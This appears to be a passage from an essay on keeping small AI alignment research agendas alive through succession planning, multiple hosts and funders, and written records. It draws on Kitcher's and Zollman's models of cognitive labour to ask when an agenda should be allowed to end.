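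Bourbaki's rule that members retire at 50 made the founders' departures routine and predictable. By the end of the 1950s the first generation had left, and mathematicians such as Jean-Pierre Serre had already taken over much of the work. Because members shared drafts, newcomers had spent years arguing with the founders over every page before they had to work without them. The group still exists and published a volume on algebraic topology in 2016.

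Bourbaki has maintained its membership better than its output. It published one volume in 1998 and the next in 2012. The founders had built its treatise on a theory of sets and structures, and later members who wanted to rebuild it on category theory, a more flexible language that was then transforming algebra, found that too much would have to change. Alexander Grothendieck left after a few years as a member. An age limit ensures that members are replaced, but their successors inherit an unfinished treatise and the founders' early choices.

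Bourbaki is a single, unusual case, because its members had university salaries and wrote for it in their spare time. A compulsory exit like Bourbaki's would be riskier for an alignment subfield with three people in it, where the founder might be the only one who can do the work. A small group could still copy the overlap, with someone other than the founder already choosing problems, dealing with funders and holding the passwords while the founder is there to correct mistakes. Sharing the passwords matters because difficulty in getting permission to change the official code was among the main obstacles for people who tried to rescue open-source projects.

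The Alignment Research Center came closest to this, since Jacob Hilton already worked there when Paul Christiano left. TransformerLens is a smaller example, since Nanda handed it over while he was still active in the field and easy to reach.

### Several hosts and funders

Adding a second host institution protects a research agenda less if both hosts rely on the same funder. Suppose an agenda's only host has a 20% chance of closing over the next few years. If a second host with the same, independent risk takes on part of the work, the chance that both close is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Now suppose both hosts rely on one funder, which has a 10% chance of withdrawing, and neither can continue the work without it. The agenda loses everything if the funder withdraws, or if the funder stays and both hosts close, so the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04, or about 14%. Most of that risk comes from the funder.

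The table extends the example. The last row assumes that either funder would pay for both hosts if the other withdrew.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every host |
|---|---|
| One host, one funder | 28% |
| Two hosts, one shared funder | 14% |
| Three hosts, one shared funder | 11% |
| Two hosts, each with its own funder | 8% |
| Two hosts, two funders who would each support both | 5% |

A second host halves the risk, but after that a second funder helps more than a third host. The second funder helps most if it is willing to step in for the first, which in practice means the two know about each other and have discussed it. The figures are invented, and real decisions are rarely independent. For example, a founder's public loss of confidence could persuade both funders to withdraw on the same day.

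Dividing a small group between cities also makes discussion harder, because its members can no longer argue over lunch and have to make an effort to talk. The German evidence suggests that established researchers manage fairly well at a distance, since their work suffered little when they lost colleagues in their own department. Students need someone nearby, so it may make sense to spread out the senior researchers and keep each student with one of them.

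By this measure, the learning-theoretic agenda is the best placed of the very small alignment subfields. It has four funders and more than one non-profit for about three full-time researchers. Several agent foundations researchers have separate hosts but depend heavily on one donor, which puts them in the second or third row of the table.

Rich and well-known institutions close too. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, and it became one of the first academic homes for research on the risks of advanced AI. It closed on 16 April 2024. By the institute's own account, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, stopped it from hiring and raising money from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Lack of money was not the cause, as the institute had received a grant of about £13 million in 2018, one of the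 largest in its field. More funders could not have saved it while its only host kept it from hiring.

Before the Future of Humanity Institute closed, its AI governance group left in 2021 to become a separate non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The group's founder, Allan Dafoe, joined DeepMind at about the same time, and Ben Garfinkel took over. The group is still working. Other researchers from the institute went to universities, companies and charities, where they continued some of its themes separately. This fits the earlier distinction between an organisation and an agenda, although it is harder to tell what happened to projects that only made sense when philosophers, mathematicians and policy researchers worked in the same building.

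The people who left in 2021 could not have known how the dispute with the university would end, but they moved while they still had a choice. The agent foundations team, by contrast, had to look for a host after the contracts had run out.

### AI agents and the written record

All these practices depend on a person eventually picking up the work, but AI agents might now do some of it. A record too long or tedious for any successor could become useful if agents can read all of it, repeat the calculations and try the next step.

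The closest thing to this in 2026 was Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. But Axiom's agents needed living experts for the worst gap, and the classification was a finished project rather than a dormant one. The agents knew what they had to prove and could check by computer whether they had succeeded.

Reviving an abandoned agenda would be harder, because someone has to decide which of its questions are still worth answering. The best candidates are probably agendas with precise problems and quick tests. For example, agents could run Alex Turner's old impact measures on new models, or search for proofs of tiling theorems that people have already stated. They would have much more trouble with an agenda whose founder never settled what would count as progress.

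If agents do become good at this, founders should keep notes on failed attempts, the raw results and their reasons for changing course. Published papers mostly describe what worked, and an agent reading them ten years later can't ask the founder why the group dropped a promising method in its second year, as a successor who has met the founder could. The notes would keep the agent from repeating failed attempts. Human successors would want them too, as the laser builders did when the people they visited answered only the questions they were asked.

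## When an agenda should be allowed to end

Keeping a research agenda going takes money and people's time, so somebody has to decide which agendas deserve it. The argument for supporting small, unpopular ones has three premises: nobody yet knows which approach will work, a small community often drops an approach for reasons unrelated to its merit, such as a death or a lost grant, and restarting a line of research takes more money and time than maintaining it. If all three are true, a field should devote some of its effort to unpopular lines, even if most of its members expect them to fail.

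### Hedging between approaches

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, which everyone thinks is more likely to succeed, or guess and build models. Every chemist sensibly chooses X-rays, and they never find the structure because only model-building would have worked.

In Kitcher's simplest formula, n people using a method have a chance p(1 − e^(−kn)) of solving the problem. Here p is the method's chance with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as people are added. Suppose p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.2 for model-building, k is 0.3 for both, and at most one method can work. Ten chemists who all use X-rays have a 57% chance of success. If three of them build models instead, the chance rises to 65%, the highest any split gives. But if there are only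 three chemists, all of them should use X-rays, because moving one to models lowers the chance from 36% to 32%.

The case for a minority approach therefore depends on how many people the field has and how promising the approach is, as well as on uncertainty. With ten chemists, having one build models is worthwhile if that method's p is above about 4%, but with five, p has to be above 18%. The relevant workforce is the whole field, which for alignment is hundreds of people, rather than the three or four in the subfield.

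Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass. If ten people can realise a method's full potential, then in his second formula five people realise half of it and one person less than 3%. A lone successor would contribute almost nothing directly, so a funder would have to add researchers or accept that it was only preserving the knowledge. Nobody knows which formula better describes a small theoretical agenda.

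Unlike real scientists, those in Kitcher's model know each method's prospects. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon found qualitatively different behaviour when they slightly relaxed two of the key assumptions in models like Kitcher's. Alignment agendas are also not always rivals, since a safe system might need results from several. The formulas are still useful because they show that someone defending an unpopular agenda has to argue that its chances are not negligible and that the popular approaches already have enough people for one more to add little.

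### Settling too early

Communities can abandon a good approach even when everyone reasons well. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). He described four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that is in fact better. Their confidence that the new one is better is 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment she thinks best, so only the last two try the new one.

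By bad luck, both get disappointing results. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment was better and a 60% chance if it was worse, so each one cuts the odds that the new treatment is better by a third. Everyone sees both results. The most confident researcher's confidence in the new treatment falls from 66% to 46%, the others end up lower, and all four go back to the old treatment. Since using the old treatment provides no information about the new one, they never discover their mistake. If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have been at about 56% and would have tried again.

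Zollman then simulated larger groups. Members start with random levels of confidence and use whichever treatment they prefer. After each round they update on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. The simulation ends when everyone has gone back to the old treatment or everyone is almost certain that the new one is better. He compared a ring, in which each member sees only two neighbours' results, with a complete network, in which everyone sees all the results. The ring found the better treatment more often but took much longer.

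One of his results is directly relevant to small agendas. When only one member of a group of six was still testing the new treatment, a complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to have nobody testing it in the next round.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports a rerun of Zollman's simulations under a wider range of conditions. In the original, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and the original 0.1-point difference, the ring always found the better treatment, compared with 99.12% of the time for the complete network, but it took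 an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20. The ring's advantage was substantial only when there were few researchers, little data and options that were hard to tell apart.

Small alignment subfields seem to meet those conditions, though Rosenstock and her co-authors warn that such simple models match real communities only loosely. They mainly object to restricting communication as a remedy. They point out that researchers could share everything and still avoid settling too early if some of them kept testing the less popular option or if the community required more data before rejecting it. Paying a few people to continue an unpopular agenda is a remedy of this kind, so their objection does not apply to it.

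Later work mostly supports this. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja rebuilt the model with different assumptions and found that the effect of connectedness depends heavily on context. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared five ways to avoid settling too early and found that greater accuracy often requires a lot of resources. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that a variety of approaches helps only with difficult problems, and adds that many ways of maintaining that variety slow agreement or split the community into camps.

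These models also leave out the harm of keeping a worse approach alive. Zollman's main simulations assume that the neglected option is better. If it is worse, his groups always end up with the right treatment, but the simulations don't count the patients who received the wrong one in the meantime. Real communities also sometimes keep approaches for reasons unrelated to merit, such as loyalty to a founder or a grant with three years left.

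Wu and O'Connor (2022) explain in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that when researchers are both stubborn and poorly connected, they can learn so slowly that their community hardly differs from one that never agrees. A small agenda whose committed members mostly read one another's work is at risk of both problems. A field that wants to keep such an agenda should therefore require its members to answer outsiders regularly.

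### The price of starting again

Restarting an agenda is hard if it needs a critical mass of researchers, because nobody gains by being the first to return. Kitcher's solution was to have a laboratory director move several people at once. The difficulty also varies by subject. Wu and O'Connor note that researchers can change projects easily in computational modelling, but may need expensive equipment or long retraining in areas such as brain imaging.

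Maintaining an agenda costs money every year, but restarting it costs money only if somebody wants it back. Suppose keeping two people on an agenda costs $400,000 a year, or $4 million over ten years. Restarting it from nothing would cost $6 million, but there is only a 30% chance that anyone will want to, so the expected cost is $1.8 million. Letting the agenda lapse is therefore cheaper on average, even though a restart would cost more than ten years of maintenance.

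If waiting for the restarted group to get up to speed would do the field $10 million of harm, the expected cost of restarting rises to 30% of $16 million, or $4.8 million, and maintenance is cheaper. These numbers are invented, but they show that the usual claim about restarting is incomplete without an estimate of how likely the field is to need the agenda and how quickly. Good records make a restart cheaper, as they did for invariant theory, and cost far less than two salaries.

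### Reasons to stop

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for when a line of research has gone wrong. He described a research programme as a core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, plus others that they adjust when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true. It is degenerating if they only explain away failures. A new theory, he wrote in a passage reprinted in *Science as Successful Prediction*, needs "corroborated excess empirical content" compared with its predecessor or rival.

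Suppose the botanist's group believes that a certain sugar protects dried mosses, and then finds a species that survives without it. The group proposes that a protein protects that species instead. If they predict that the plants will die when the protein is blocked, and they do, the group has learned something from the adjustment. If they add another protective substance every time a species does not fit, the programme is degenerating.

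Funders cannot tell from Lakatos's test when to stop supporting an agenda. According to the study notes *Imre Lakatos (1922-1974)*, progress is often visible only in hindsight, so Lakatos advised toleration. His test also works better for agendas that make predictions about the world than for mathematical ones. For agent foundations, a rough equivalent might be whether a definition devised for one problem also solves another that its author did not have in mind.

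Even if a field gains from continuing an unpopular line of research, the people who work on it may lose. In the best division of the ten chemists, the three who build models have a 12% chance of success between them, or 4% each if they are equally likely to get the credit. The seven who use X-rays have about 7.5% each. Ambition would therefore draw the model-builders back to X-rays, although under other conditions it would lead some scientists to less crowded methods, as Kitcher hoped. Wu and O'Connor argue that fairness may require compensating people who take on this kind of risk. The risk is greatest for junior researchers, who need results to get their next job. Those who enter a subfield shortly before it collapses tend to publish less for years afterwards. It would be fairer to ask senior people with secure posts to keep a doubtful agenda alive than to recruit doctoral students for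 it.

Alignment also has few people, and many of them think it has little time. Keeping two researchers on each of the fourteen or so smallest agendas would take about 28 people, under 5% of the roughly 600 in technical AI safety. But the few people who could do this work might be unusually valuable elsewhere, so the percentage probably understates the loss to other work.

Kitcher's model of rival theories helps with the question of when an agenda should end. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the more and less promising theories are true, with q₁ + q₂ = 1. If everyone works on the more promising theory, the field gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false, so the expected value is (q₁ − q₂)u₁. If the field divides its effort, it gains a smaller amount u₂ when one theory overcomes its current difficulties and the other does not. With enough people on both, the expected value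 of dividing is pu₂, where p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its difficulties.

Suppose q₁ and p are both 0.6, u₁ is 10 and u₂ is 5. Dividing is then worth 3 and committing is worth 2. If time is so short that u₁, the value of having everyone on the right theory now, rises to 20, committing is worth 4 and the field should stop hedging. This is the best argument for abandoning minority agendas when AI is advancing quickly, but it relies on Kitcher's assumption that a wrong commitment loses only as much as a right one gains. If a wrong commitment lost 30 instead of 20, committing would be worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0, and dividing would be better again. People who fear catastrophe from a failed approach to alignment therefore have a reason to hedge even when time is short, provided that the minority approach could produce something useful before it is too late.

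### Refuted or orphaned

An agenda is refuted if evidence or argument has shown that its central assumptions are false or that its methods can't answer its questions. It is orphaned if it has lost its people or money without being refuted, and counting papers doesn't reveal which of the two has happened.

A community can also abandon an agenda too early. In the early twentieth century, doctors disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in samples from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers concluded that bacteria could not live in the stomach. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the bacterial explanation in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Zollman used this case as an example of a community settling too early,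 and Wu and O'Connor later cited it.

Five questions that an outsider could investigate would help to tell the two apart:

| Question | Suggests refuted | Suggests orphaned |
|---|---|---|
| Why did people leave? | They published a specific claim that had failed | Death, a new job, lost funding or lack of time |
| When did the decline begin? | While the founder and the money were still there | Only after one of them had gone |
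| Was there a decisive test? | Yes, and independent groups got the same result | No, or the test could have missed a success |
| How did successors answer objections? | By adding exceptions | With new results, or nobody raised a serious objection |
| What did former members do when they had the chance to continue? | Worked on something else | Went back to the same questions |

A decisive test should count most, because the other signs are easier to misread. Interest in foliations fell while William Thurston was still working on them, because he was solving the problems too quickly for others to join in. Former members may persist out of loyalty, or give up because they have children to support. Expert agreement can also mislead, because researchers who share assumptions, methods and data are more likely to confirm one another's findings, according to *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in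 Science* (2024). If ten such groups agree that an approach is hopeless, their agreement may be little more evidence than one group's opinion.

People who leave an agenda could help others decide whether it should end by publishing how far their confidence has fallen and why. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated two groups of chemists choosing between the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and the theory that it takes up oxygen. One group measured how much gas a burning material absorbed, and the other measured its change in weight. When the groups told each other only what each theory predicted, those measuring gas went on favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

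By these signs, Piero Anversa's claims about regrowing heart muscle were refuted, because other laboratories could not reproduce them. Max Delbrück's hope of finding a physical paradox in heredity was also refuted, although his methods survived. Peter Eckersley's question about what markets optimise looks orphaned, because he died before anyone had tested it much. Agent foundations also looks orphaned, because its sponsors objected mainly to how long it would take, and its researchers carried on. But an agenda that no available test could refute would also look orphaned.

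For a case like that, a funder could pay two or three capable outsiders with no stake in the agenda to spend six months on the main objection, with the remaining members available to answer questions. Everyone should agree beforehand on what would count as resolving the objection. If the outsiders make headway, the funder has found possible successors. Six months without progress wouldn't refute a hard agenda, but the outsiders' report would give the next funder more to go on than a falling number of papers.
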